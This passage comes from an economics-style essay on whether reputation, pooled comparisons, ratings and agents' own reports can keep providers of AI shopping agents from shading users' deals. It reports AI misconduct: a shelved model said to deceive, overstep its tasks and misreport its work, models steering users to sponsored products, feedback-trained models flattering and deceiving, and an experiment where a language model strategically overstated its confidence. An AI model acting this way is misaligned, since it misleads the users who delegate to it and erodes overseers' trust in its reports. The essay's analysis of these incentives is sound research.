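*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a similar imbalance in a model of AI agents that look for work. An agent's reputation is what clients believe about it from public information, while its "self-esteem" also draws on its private tests, so it is generally more accurate. In the household's case, the provider runs the private tests and has no obligation to publish the bad results.

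### Pooling users' records

Users could close part of this gap by sharing their comparisons. Twenty-eight households making two comparisons a year would collect the 56 they need in one year, and a thousand households would collect them in about ten days.

*Transparency and Negotiated Prices* (Grennan and Swanson, 2020) examines a database in which about 17 percent of US hospitals shared what they paid for supplies. Prices for identical products varied a lot between hospitals. After joining, hospitals that had been paying high prices for products they bought in large quantities saved 3.9 percent on those that doctors choose, such as stents and artificial hips, and 1.6 percent on commodities such as gloves. The average effect across all hospitals was small and uncertain, partly because contracts took time to renegotiate.

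The researchers also asked whether the database helped managers check the staff who did the buying, which is close to what a principal would want from pooled records. They found better evidence that it helped hospitals learn how low a price their suppliers would accept.

The hospital database worked because everyone was buying the same stent. Households rarely buy the same thing on the same terms. Two flights on the same route may differ by date and luggage, so even a thousand users' bills may be a poor guide to what any one of them should have paid. Results also depend on the user. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites experiments in which the outcomes of delegated negotiations varied substantially between principals. Pooled records would therefore mix the agent's skill with the quality of its users' instructions.

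That paper doesn't need matching purchases because it scores AI negotiators against what two perfectly rational bargainers would do, in theory, in a supply-chain negotiation. But the calculation requires a model of what the deal is worth to each side. Researchers can set those values in an experiment, whereas in a real sale each side has good reason to hide its own.

Pooling also assumes that the agent treats all its users alike. Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, contrast a web service, where the same program handles every request, with a barber, who decides how much care to take with each customer. One person's bad experience is therefore a better warning to others about the web service than about the barber. An AI agent resembles the web service, but its provider could give some users more computing time or have the agent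 accept worse deals only for people who never check. Users who contribute comparisons are likely to be those who do check, so their average might look fine while others overpay.

Even with a good pooled record, customers can give up on a good provider. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, simulated 15 firms and 5,000 customers who arrive one after another and see earlier customers' experiences. Each customer puts firms through a series of pass-or-fail checks before buying. Once a firm's record looks bad enough, nobody tries it again and its record stops changing, so the hot stove effect applies to the whole market. In simulations that varied the cost of checking, most of the abandoned firms were worth considering and had failed several early checks by chance. Lowering that cost saved many of them, because customers were then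 willing to try firms with weaker records.

The amount of detail in the shared record also mattered. When customers could make all five checks before buying, an average of 13.3 of the 15 firms survived if the record showed which check a firm had failed, and 6.7 survived if it showed only whether the firm had passed overall. Customers in this model also find out after buying whether the purchase met their needs, which is more than most principals learn about the terms of their deals.

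Detailed records are harder to share, however. A list of someone's purchases can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or money trouble, and a business may have promised a supplier to keep its prices secret. Lucier and colleagues use the example of a caterer who cannot accommodate a guest's dietary restriction. The next customer would learn more from that reason than from a record that only says "failed," but the reason also reveals something about the guest's health or religion.

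## When the fear of losing customers keeps a provider honest

A provider that can detect a gap of $1.60 per purchase within a day knows far better than its customers how much shading would cost them and how much the provider would earn from it. It might still hold back because it would lose business if they found out. Economists study this with repeated games, models in which the same parties deal with each other many times and can react to what happened before.

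Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm would keep its promises about quality if no court could enforce them and its managers placed no value on honesty. They concluded that the firm delivers only if the future profit it would lose by cheating is worth more than the one-time gain. Under perfect competition the price just covers the cost, so the firm has no future profit to lose and always cheats. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality. Honest service therefore requires a price above cost. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, similarly found that a premium for high quality removes sellers' temptation to cut quality and profit "before buyers catch on".

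### The honesty condition

Let m be the provider's margin on an honest deal and g the extra it gains by shading one. The discount factor d is today's value of a dollar of profit from the customer's next deal. It is below 1 because of interest and because customers sometimes leave for unrelated reasons. Each time the provider shades a deal, there is a probability p that the customer notices and leaves for good.

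From the next deal onward, an honest provider can expect profits from this customer worth

d × m + d² × m + d³ × m + … = d × m / (1 − d)

Shading one deal puts that sum at risk with probability p. Honesty pays if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

g ≤ p × d × m / (1 − d), or g/m ≤ d × p / (1 − d)

A provider that plans to shade every deal faces the same condition.

If m = $1, g = $5 and d = 0.99, the household's future business is worth $99 to the provider, so the chance of detection must be at least 5/99, or about 5 percent per deal, to keep the provider honest. The $5 is 1 percent of a typical purchase in the household example, and losing it on each of 20 purchases a year would cost the household $100. At that rate of purchase, d = 0.99 means that future profit loses about 18 percent of its value with each year of delay.

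The household sees a comparison for one purchase in ten. If it recognises shading in 30 percent of those cases, p is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 percent. Shading then gains the provider $5 at an expected loss of $2.97, so it is profitable. Over the whole relationship, a provider that always shades earns about $151 from the household on average, and an honest one earns $100.

Klein and Leffler assumed that if a firm cheats one buyer, every buyer knows by the next period. Under that assumption, p equals 1, and the same provider would refuse to cheat for any gain below $99. Klein and Leffler also noted that forgetful or newly arrived customers would make honesty more expensive to secure.

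The 30 percent recognition rate is a guess, and an experiment suggests that it may be too high. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an ebook, after secretly marking a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of those who used a search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent picked one. When a chatbot was told to push those books, 61.2 percent of its users picked one, and only 22 percent noticed any bias. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, 41 percent still picked a sponsored book and 15 percent noticed bias. With a recognition rate of 15 percent, the provider in the example would refuse only gains below about $1.50. However, these readers had no other deal to compare with theirs, and a household that has a neighbour's receipt might do better.

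The formula also assumes that all customers who notice will leave. In the experiment, participants could swap their book for a dollar, and about a third kept the book. After participants learned which books the chatbot had pushed, that share fell by only about 5 percentage points. Little was at stake with a free ebook, so people might react more strongly to losing money.

A more serious problem is that customers also leave honest providers by mistake. Prices vary by $75 for other reasons, so an extra $5 is hard to notice. Suppose the household judges by price alone and leaves whenever a comparison shows that it overpaid by more than about $44. It would leave after 30 percent of comparisons with the shading provider, but also after 27.7 percent with an honest one. Honesty would therefore save the provider very few customers, and the largest gain from shading it would refuse falls from $2.97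 to about 6 cents. For p to be as high as 3 percent, the household usually has to discover the shading in some way other than by price, such as by learning that a seller pays the provider commission.

Customers could pay more for honesty, as Klein and Leffler, and also Shapiro, propose. With p at 3 percent, a margin of $1.68 per deal would be enough, and the household would pay about $14 more a year to avoid losing $100. But if p were 0.3 percent, the margin would have to be nearly $17, and the premium would cost the household over $300 a year, three times what the shading costs. The household also couldn't tell whether its premium was large enough, because it doesn't know m, g or p.

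Klein and Leffler saw heavy spending on a brand as another sign of good conduct, because it makes sense only if a firm expects profitable repeat business. AiNews' *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private* describes a similar current campaign, in which Anthropic advertised, including in Super Bowl commercials, that its Claude assistant would not show ads in conversations. Users would see at once if the company broke that promise, so the spending is fairly good evidence that it will keep it. It is weaker evidence about hidden conduct, because customers who never notice shading keep paying.

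### Where the gain comes from

Commissions are the most direct source of conflict between a provider's interests and its users'. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, it wrote in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) that merchants would pay "a small fee" and that the fee would not influence product results. It also wrote that when ChatGPT ranked merchants selling the same product, it would consider whether they had enabled Instant Checkout, "to optimize the user experience." Quick checkout may well benefit users, but the merchants that offered it were also the ones that paid OpenAI, so a user could not have told whether a ranking was designed for convenience or revenue.

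Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's 4% Fee Confirms Marketplace Economics* compares ChatGPT's 4 percent fee with Amazon's typical 15 percent. On a $500 purchase, the fees are $20 and $75, but a provider does not always gain the full fee by shading. If the agent steers the household to a model that costs $25 more at the same shop, a 4 percent commission rises by only $1, and a 3 percent chance of detection is enough to deter that. If the agent picks a shop that pays commission over a cheaper one that doesn't, the provider gains the full $20 or a little more, and the chance of detection would have to be at least 20 percent to deter it.

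OpenAI does not currently face this temptation. The company soon moved away from Instant Checkout, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Owen (2026) explains in *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* that the company initially takes no cut of purchases through its new wallet, though they could become a source of revenue later.

Advertising could also give a provider a reason to steer its recommendations. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced a US trial in February for users of its free and cheapest paid plans, and by August it had launched ads in Britain, Japan, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea. It promises to label the ads, keep them separate from answers and never let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. Pro subscribers, who were the first to get the wallet that lets agents pay, see no ads, so for now advertisers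 are not paying to reach the users whose agents can spend money. OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That is good evidence about ads that users can see, but hidden steering probably wouldn't change those measures either.

Models will steer users toward sponsored products if their operators ask them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites a test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after mild prompting from the operator. In the paper's own tests, the most effective short instruction a user could add cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, on average, in ten open-source models and reduced it to zero in two OpenAI models. The instruction is easy to add, but a user has to suspect steering first.

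A provider that runs its own shop, as with the "bowling-shoe" agents described earlier, can gain the entire profit on a sale that would otherwise go elsewhere. Some retailers ban outside agents, as Steele reports, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon, as LaMontagne notes in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*. Customers of such shops may have only the shop's own agent to use. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for providers, advertisers and others whose aims shape an agent alongside the user's. Users who don't know about this influence cannot react to it, so p in the formula is low.

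Finally, a provider can save on computation. OpenAI cites infrastructure costs as a reason for carrying ads, and Built In's *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT. What Does That Mean for Users?* puts the company's planned spending on data centres at $1.4 trillion over eight years. If a provider saves 20 cents by having its agent contact three sellers instead of twelve, and the household pays $25 more as a result, the provider's gain is so small that a 0.2 percent chance of detection would deter it. Even a household that judged by price alone, and so made mistakes, could deter savings of up to about 35 cents in this example.

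The fear of losing customers does more to stop a provider from wasting its customers' money than from pocketing it. A larger gain for the provider makes cheating more tempting, but the chance of being caught depends more on how much the customer loses. A commission is harder to deter than waste because it can turn most of the customer's loss into the provider's gain.

The fear of losing customers disciplines a provider most when customers can see its conduct directly. Built In reports that OpenAI turned off app recommendations because irrelevant suggestions annoyed paying subscribers. The subscribers did not need to compare deals to notice the problem.

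### What the reputation models add

The honesty condition relies on a relationship with no known end. If both sides knew that the twentieth purchase would be the last, the provider would cheat on it because there would be no future business to lose. The customer would expect this, so the provider would gain nothing by being honest on the nineteenth. The same reasoning applies to every earlier purchase, back to the first.

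Two 1982 papers, one by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and the other by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed how a small doubt can stop this unravelling. They studied a monopolist that faces a series of possible rivals and loses money whenever it fights one. If the rivals think there is even a slight chance that this monopolist always fights, an ordinary monopolist gains by imitating that type until few rivals remain. Similarly, an unscrupulous provider could find it worthwhile to behave scrupulously for years. But each rival in the model sees how the monopolist treated the earlier ones. Where deals are rarely observed, that assumption fails, and an unscrupulous provider has little reason to behave well.

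Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (1989) showed that a good reputation can guarantee a patient seller a minimum payoff. In their model, as Jurca and Faltings summarise it, a long-lived player faces a series of one-time opponents who can see all earlier play and think the player may be committed to a fixed way of behaving. The guarantee holds in every equilibrium, meaning any situation where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour.

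Suppose customers initially think there is a 1 percent chance that a provider is incorruptible, and entrust it with large purchases only if they think it is at least 50 percent likely to treat them honestly. Whenever they hold back, they think honest treatment is less than 50 percent likely, so seeing it more than doubles their estimate of the chance that the provider is incorruptible. Six doublings would raise that estimate from 1 percent to 64 percent, past the 50 percent threshold, so a provider that always behaves well misses out on large purchases at most six times.

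This argument assumes that the household sees the provider's conduct clearly every time, but the household has only a few noisy comparisons. In 1992 Fudenberg and Levine extended their result to customers who see only noisy outcomes. A sufficiently patient provider can still secure nearly the full value of its reputation if honest and dishonest conduct lead to different outcomes on average and customers can observe those outcomes.

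That proviso fails for repairs, where the household never sees a comparison. It holds for the other purchases, but it calls for unrealistic patience. By the method used earlier for the $25 gap, the household would need about 1,400 comparisons to detect $5 of shading, and collecting them would take some 700 years. With d = 0.99, a dollar of profit on the five-hundredth purchase, 25 years away, is worth less than a cent today. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) makes the general point that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a delay.

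In Bengt Holmström's 1999 paper on career concerns, nobody knows a manager's ability, including the manager. Employers judge ability by output and set future pay accordingly, so the manager works hard to look able. This incentive is strongest early on and fades as employers learn the manager's ability, unless that ability keeps changing, as a provider's may when it replaces its model. Employers in the paper see the output, but a customer who delegates a deal sees only part of the result. A provider with similar concerns therefore has good reason to work on what customers do see, such as speed and completed purchases, and much less reason to bargain for the last $5.

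Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson (2004) found that a reputation that rests on imitation cannot last forever when customers see conduct imperfectly. An opportunistic provider eventually exploits its customers' confidence, as in the earlier example of shading after five good years. Its results then diverge from an honest provider's, and in the long run customers learn what it is. The finding assumes that the provider's type stays the same and that customers receive enough signals to eventually tell the two kinds of conduct apart. With so few comparisons, the long run could be centuries, and the provider's incentive to behave well would weaken long before its reputation did.

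### One customer or the whole business

A common reply is that a large provider risks much more than one household's subscription. ChatGPT has nearly 100 million paying users, according to Inquisitr, and a scandal about secret commissions could drive away a large share of them. On this view, the formula greatly understates what the provider stands to lose.

The argument holds for a provider that shades a single deal. With a million households like the one in the example, it would risk $99 million to gain $5, so a one-in-twenty-million chance of losing them all would be enough to deter it. But a provider that shades is unlikely to stop at one deal. If it shades all its households' purchases, it gains $5 million each time they all buy something and risks the same $99 million. The gain and the possible loss are both a million times larger than for one household, so the condition is the same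 as before, except that p is now the chance of a scandal that drives everyone away.

If no households left quietly, the chance of a scandal would have to be about 5 percent per round of purchases, or 65 percent a year, to keep the provider honest. If 3 percent of households also notice the cheating and leave quietly in each round, the chance of a scandal needs to be only about 2 percent per round, or 35 percent a year. Many people would consider a scandal that likely for a famous company. But if the scandal drove away only one household in ten, it would have to be almost certain within the year. Customers may stay because they have nowhere better to go, and Jurca and Faltings show that a provider can then cheat occasionally and keep them.

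Poor service from a large provider is more likely to be exposed. Klein and Leffler observed that the friends and relatives of a large firm's customer are more likely to be its customers too, so bad news reaches more people who can use it. A large provider also has more employees who might talk and attracts more reporters. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that word of mouth brings good firms more customers even if buyers judge quality imperfectly after using the product.

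Private complaints are a weak trigger, though. Among a million households, about 100,000 would see a comparison in each round. If they judged by price alone, 30,000 would suspect a shading provider and 27,700 would suspect an honest one, so a reporter could collect plenty of angry stories about either.

A provider can also choose which deals to shade. With the comparison rates assumed earlier and the same 30 percent chance of recognition, p would be 4.5 percent for appliances, 3 percent for flights, 1.5 percent for furniture and zero for repairs. The provider would refuse gains of up to $4.46 on an appliance, $2.97 on a flight and $1.49 on furniture, but would take any gain on a repair. Shading only repairs would also make a scandal less likely, because customers would have nothing to compare.

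The provider could also lose profit from its other products, but Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, finds that reputation carries over from one product to another only for a firm with a monopoly on at least one product.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI gave up a planned product because it fell short of the company's standards. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and that its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its tasks without checking back. The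 model could also fail to report accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

The decision had a real cost. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the new model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at handling tasks without human help. People would pay for that ability in an agent that shops for them. The loss was probably only a delay, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

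OpenAI's decision to shelve the model should raise a customer's trust only somewhat. Users notice when an agent does things they never asked for, so some of the model's faults would have come to light anyway, and a provider that cared only about profit might have shelved it too. If a scrupulous company would have done so 90 percent of the time and an unscrupulous one 60 percent (both figures are invented), a customer who started at even odds should now put the chance that OpenAI is scrupulous at 60 percent.

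OpenAI's own testers found the faults before any customer used the model. This is an encouraging sign of competence and of a provider's willingness to act on what only it can measure. But OpenAI made no money from the faults, whereas a provider that shades deals profits for as long as it continues. A model that misreports its own work would also make shading harder to notice, so holding it back protected one of the few ways principals learn about their deals. Turning down a hidden commission on a household's repairs would be a different test, because the provider would give up money on every job, and customers and reporters would be unlikely to find out whether it had taken the commission.

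## What user ratings and the agent's own reports measure

A household that can't judge its agent can look up what other customers thought of it, or read the agent's own account of its work. Star ratings work fairly well on sites such as eBay, where buyers can see whether the item matches the description. Ratings of delegated deals mostly reflect things like the agent's speed and manners rather than the terms it got.

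### How a rating comes about

Information can get lost at every step of the rating process. A buyer has an experience, such as receiving a torn postcard, decides whether to rate the seller at all, and picks a score, which may be kinder than the buyer's real opinion. The site combines the scores into an average or a percentage. Later buyers use that figure to choose a seller and decide how much to pay, which gives sellers a reason to treat today's customer well.

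*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) describes how ratings work in a large online market for freelance work. When a contract ends, the employer has 14 days to score the freelancer from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Skills and quality of work count for 20 percent each, and availability, keeping to the schedule, communication and cooperation count for 15 percent each. The site averages the scores, giving larger contracts more weight, and neither side sees the other's rating before leaving its own. About 82 percent of employers leave a rating.

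The weights affect which freelancer gets the higher rating. A pleasant and punctual freelancer who does mediocre work might get 3 for skills and quality and 5 for everything else, which makes 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. A freelancer with the scores reversed gets 3.8.

### Ratings where buyers can judge the goods

Paul Resnick and colleagues (2006) tested how much more buyers pay a seller with a good record, with the help of an established eBay dealer in vintage postcards. He sold matched batches of cards under his own name, which had about 2,000 positive ratings and one negative, and under new names with about ten positive ratings. Buyers paid roughly 8 percent more when he used his own name. Because the cards and the seller were the same, the difference must come from the record. In a second trial, one or two negative ratings did not reduce what buyers would pay a new seller.

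Negative ratings seem to matter more to sellers with something to lose. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu (2010) followed eBay sellers over time and found that a seller's weekly sales went from growing by 5 percent to shrinking by 8 percent when the first negative rating arrived. Later negative ratings came 25 percent faster and had less effect. Sellers about to leave eBay also received more negative ratings than usual, as the honesty condition predicts for a seller with little future business left. But the ratings weren't assigned at random, so these sellers may have had other troubles.

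Ratings are a weaker guide when quality is harder to see. Ginger Jin and Andrew Kato bought ungraded baseball cards whose sellers had vouched for their condition, then had a professional agency grade the cards. Better-rated sellers were more honest, but the price differences between sellers were too small to cover the losses a buyer could expect from false claims.

Many dissatisfied buyers say nothing. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015) found that the median eBay seller had 100 percent positive ratings, and that even a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21 percent. They proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, so that silence counts against the seller. Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, the first from 150 sales and the second from 300. Both score 99 percent on the usual measure, but they score 66 and 33 percent on the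 new one. Buyers were more likely to return to eBay after dealing with sellers who scored well on the new measure. They were also more likely to return in an experiment that moved such sellers up the search results.

Scores can also rise when quality doesn't. In the freelance market, the share of contracts with a perfect five stars grew from 33 to 85 percent in six years. To find out whether employers were happier, Filippas and colleagues used scores that the site had collected privately, promising not to show them to freelancers or other employers. Over about nine months, the private scores fell while the public scores for the same contracts rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4 percent gave at least four stars in public.

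Employers' written comments also suggest that ratings became inflated. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Comparing the wording of reviews with their scores suggests that more than half of the rise in scores over six years was inflation.

The site later published the private scores in batches, so that freelancers could not tell who had given which score. Those scores immediately began to rise too. Employers no longer had to fear an angry reply, so they most likely raised their scores to avoid harming the freelancer's prospects. People probably feel less pity for software, so ratings of AI agents may inflate less than ratings of freelancers or hosts. The researchers suggest that ratings of products and restaurants also inflate less.

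### Ratings without the comparison deal

In most of these markets, raters know how good the service was, even if they won't admit it, and remedies for dishonest ratings rely on that knowledge. For example, Jurca and Faltings propose first letting a provider admit a failure and refund the customer. If the provider claims to have done well and the customer disagrees, both pay a penalty. Their model assumes that the customer can tell good service from bad without error. Other schemes pay customers more when their ratings fit what other customers report. If nobody has seen the comparison deal, such payments could reward customers for agreeing on how quick and polite the agent was.

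The household example shows how little a better price would affect an agent's score. Suppose each user starts from five stars, takes one off if the agent was slow or asked too many questions, and takes off another if a comparison shows an overpayment above the $44 cut-off used earlier. With one comparison for every ten purchases, the poor agent loses a star for overpaying in about 4 percent of purchases and the good agent in about 2.8 percent. Saving the household $500 a year therefore raises the good agent's average rating by only about 0.012 stars.

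A small annoyance can outweigh a good agent's advantage in ratings. If the good agent irritates users in 7 percent of purchases because it haggles longer, and the poor agent does so in 5 percent, the good agent averages 4.902 and the poor agent 4.910. More ratings would not correct this ranking, and a registry that attaches scores to agents' identities would spread the mistake more widely. Participants in Project Deal likewise rated deals by the stronger and weaker agents as equally fair.

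A provider that used the scores to choose between the two agents would probably choose the poor one. It would need about 17,700 ratings of each agent to detect the difference at the error rates used earlier. With a million such households, it could collect that many in a day if two-thirds of users left a rating. The provider may not intend to skew anyone's deals, and could simply be picking the version its customers prefer.

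Training can have a similar effect. Developers often train a model to give more of the kinds of answers that people prefer when comparing its responses. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) cites research in which training on human feedback led models to flatter, manipulate and deceive. If the people who judge a shopping agent see the chat and the receipt but not the comparison deal, the agent can improve its scores by explaining its purchases persuasively, and it gains little by bargaining for the last $25.

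AI negotiators that make a better impression tend to get slightly worse deals. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models negotiate with one another over a job offer, a service price and a licence, and used AI judges to score each model's reputation and count its lies. A model's share of the gain was 1.8 percentage points smaller for each standard deviation by which its reputation score rose relative to its opponent's. More lying went with a larger share, by a similar amount. But GPT-5 had one of the best reputation scores and was also the strongest at haggling over a price. The judges were not the negotiators' principals, so these results are only indirect evidence about user ratings.

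### Honest experts who avoid the right action

Concern for reputation can make even a loyal expert serve customers worse. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows this with a model of a car mechanic, and *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024), an MIT economics lecture, explains the model step by step.

Each car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Suppose the right repair is worth $100 to the driver and the wrong one costs the driver $200. An honest mechanic cares about the driver's gains and losses as if they were his own. A bad mechanic replaces every engine. Drivers can see which repairs the mechanic did in the past, but not whether they were the right ones.

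If honest mechanics always do the right repair, they replace half of the engines. Each replacement therefore doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Drivers who initially see a 1 percent chance that the mechanic is bad will raise it to 56 percent after seven replacements in a row and 72 percent after eight. With these payoffs, they stop hiring once the chance exceeds two-thirds, so an eighth replacement would end the business.

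Suppose an honest mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row and the eighth car really needs a new one. If he replaces it, he gains $100 but gets no more customers. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses $200 but proves he is honest, because a bad mechanic never does tune-ups. He can then expect $100 from every later car. The tune-up earns him more overall if his discount factor is above 0.75. At the 0.99 used for the provider earlier, the later cars are worth $9,900.

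The eighth driver can work out that an honest mechanic would now do a tune-up whatever the car needs, and a bad one would replace the engine whatever it needs. The driver would lose $50 on average either way, so stays at home. But then the seventh replacement ends the business, and the honest mechanic has the same reason to avoid it. The argument repeats back to the first car. If drivers always hire a mechanic they know to be honest, a sufficiently patient mechanic whose honesty is in any doubt never gets hired.

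Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, found that the same thing can happen when customers are free to stay away and every action that would attract them might also look like a sign of a bad expert. It can happen even if customers learn how the repairs turned out, as long as that information is imperfect.

A shopping agent could face a similar choice if its provider earned commission from certain shops. A disloyal agent would always buy from those shops, and a loyal one would do so only when they had the best deal. Customers who saw where the agent bought, but not what other shops offered, would become suspicious after repeated purchases from shops that paid commission. The loyal agent's provider could protect its reputation by having the agent buy elsewhere, even at a higher price.

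Complete collapse is unlikely in this market. Each driver visits the mechanic only once, whereas a household that keeps the same agent for years might care about the long run. Ely and Välimäki show that the loss is avoidable when all parties care about the long run. Reputation also works better if customers think an expert is much more likely to be one who always does the right thing than a bad one. But a provider is tempted to avoid a correct purchase whenever making it would look suspicious enough to drive customers away.

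### A deal the agent should refuse

Walking away is another correct action that can look bad. Suppose the household asks its agent to buy a second-hand sofa. The sofa is worth $480 to the household, but the seller won't go below $560. The comparison deal is no purchase, so a loyal agent buys nothing. An agent that always closes a deal buys the sofa for at least $560, and the household receives a sofa that looks fine.

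Suppose users give an average of 4.8 stars for a completed purchase and 2.5 when the agent finds nothing, and that walking away is right for one request in ten. A loyal agent, which walks away when it should, then averages 0.9 × 4.8 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 4.57 stars, while an agent that always buys averages 4.8. At 20 requests a year, the second agent makes two purchases it should have declined, which cost the household $160.

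The scores would be equal only if users discovered about 61 percent of the bad purchases and gave one star each time, but the household sees a comparison for only 10 percent. An agent could improve its score by explaining why it walked away, but a lazy agent that had contacted only one seller could give the same explanation.

Customers reward human experts for verdicts they like. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of vehicle emission tests in California, found that car owners were 30 percent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. That was a sensible choice for the owners, since most people who take such a test want to pass, but the sofa's buyer is worse off getting the answer they like.

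In PieArena, four of the 13 AI models accepted terms worse than walking away in 2 to 5 percent of cases. PieArena had excluded models that did not reliably walk away when no deal could benefit both sides, so the rate among all available models is probably higher.

### The agent's account of its own work

Principals learn about the bargaining mainly from the agent. Arghal and colleagues study a simple kind of report, in which an agent says how confident it is before the user decides whether to hand over a task.

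In their model, the user can do the task herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay the agent a fee that she minds less than the effort and risk failure. The agent collects the fee even if it fails. The user doesn't know how able the agent is, or whether it is honest or strategic. Each task is either easy or hard for the agent, and a more able agent finds more tasks easy. Before each task, the agent privately learns which kind it is and reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. The user learns whether the agent could do the task only if she delegates it.

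Suppose a finished task is worth $50 to the user, doing it herself costs $20 of effort and the agent charges $5. Delegating saves $15, so she should do it only if the chance of success is above 1 − 15/50, or 70 percent. Suppose also that the agent succeeds at 90 percent of easy tasks and 40 percent of hard ones, and that half of its tasks are easy. If strategic agents always report high confidence, she can still act on a high report if she thinks at least one agent in three is honest. Below that, she should ignore the reports and do the work herself.

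Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If users expected every agent to tell the truth, they would take a report of high confidence to mean the task was easy, and they would blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent would then report high confidence on hard tasks too, because failing would not hurt its reputation.

A strategic agent can bluff more when the user trusts it more. If a single failure would end the user's trust in it, an agent that cares enough about future fees bluffs only some of the time, but it bluffs more often the more the user believes in its honesty and ability. If its reputation can survive a failure, it always bluffs. An agent can also claim low confidence to avoid a task that might expose it, but in the model this happens only if the user thinks most agents are dishonest.

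The researchers then gave a language model the agent's role and told it the true chance of success for each task, so that any false report would be deliberate rather than a misjudgment. They varied the user's beliefs and the importance of future fees across 100 combinations. The model claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It reported easy tasks correctly 98 percent of the time.

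The model bluffed less than the theory predicted, partly because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate. When the user would certainly have accepted a high report, the model put the chance of acceptance at 68 percent on average. A model that predicted its users' decisions more accurately might therefore bluff more.

In a second test, the model answered multiple-choice maths questions and estimated its own chance of being right. It was already overconfident outside the game, where its confidence averaged 82 percent and its accuracy was 73 percent. The game doubled this gap. When the model claimed at least 90 percent confidence, it was right 87 percent of the time outside the game and 74 percent of the time within it.

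The researchers also calculated how much a user would lose over two tasks from the bluffing measured in the first test. A user who believed the reports would lose 68 percent of what she would have gained from an honest agent. Of that loss, 71 percent comes from information missing from the reports because of the bluffing, so even a user who knew exactly how the agent bluffed would lose about 48 percent of the gains. If all agents were strategic, a user who believed the reports would be better off with no agent unless at least 64 percent of agents were able.

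The 68 percent figure is a poor guide to longer relationships, because the model ends after two tasks. On the first task the agent risks only one later fee, and on the second it has no future business to protect. Arghal and colleagues argue that the second task can represent the rest of a longer relationship, with more weight for a more patient agent. This weighting accounts for how much the agent could lose, but not for what a user could learn from twenty results instead of one. The user in the model also considers only the current task, so she never tests the agent with a small job or threatens to leave if it exaggerates again.

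In another respect, the model overstates what the agent's customers can learn. In the model, the user always finds out whether a delegated task succeeded, but a household usually doesn't find out whether it got the best price. Suppose an agent says it is 90 percent sure that no better price was available and is right only 74 percent of the time. With the same error rates as before, the household would have to check about 30 such claims to show that the agent was overconfident, which would take 15 years at two comparisons a year. A thousand households together could do it in less than a week if they recorded the agent's claims and could tell whether a better price paid by a neighbour had also been available to the agent.

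## Experiments on reputation in markets where buyers cannot judge the service

Economists have tested reputation by running the same market twice, once with sellers buyers can recognise and once with anonymous sellers. Many of these experiments use a game from Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 model of credence goods. The players are usually students, but in 2026 researchers also gave the roles to AI models.

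### The game

A buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be small or big, and only the expert knows which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 points and solves a small problem, while an expensive one costs 6 points and solves either kind. The expert posts a price for each treatment, and the buyer decides whether to trade. The buyer gets 10 points if the problem is solved and nothing if it isn't, but pays in both cases. Anyone who doesn't trade gets 1.6 points.

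Sellers in the laboratory most often asked 6 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. At these prices, an honest seller and the buyer each earn 3 points on average. A seller who always gives the cheap treatment and charges 8 earns 6 points every time, and the buyer loses 3 on average. This seller undertreats buyers with big problems and overcharges those with small ones. Overtreatment, or giving the expensive treatment for a small problem, earns the seller less than overcharging because the expensive treatment costs 4 points more to provide.

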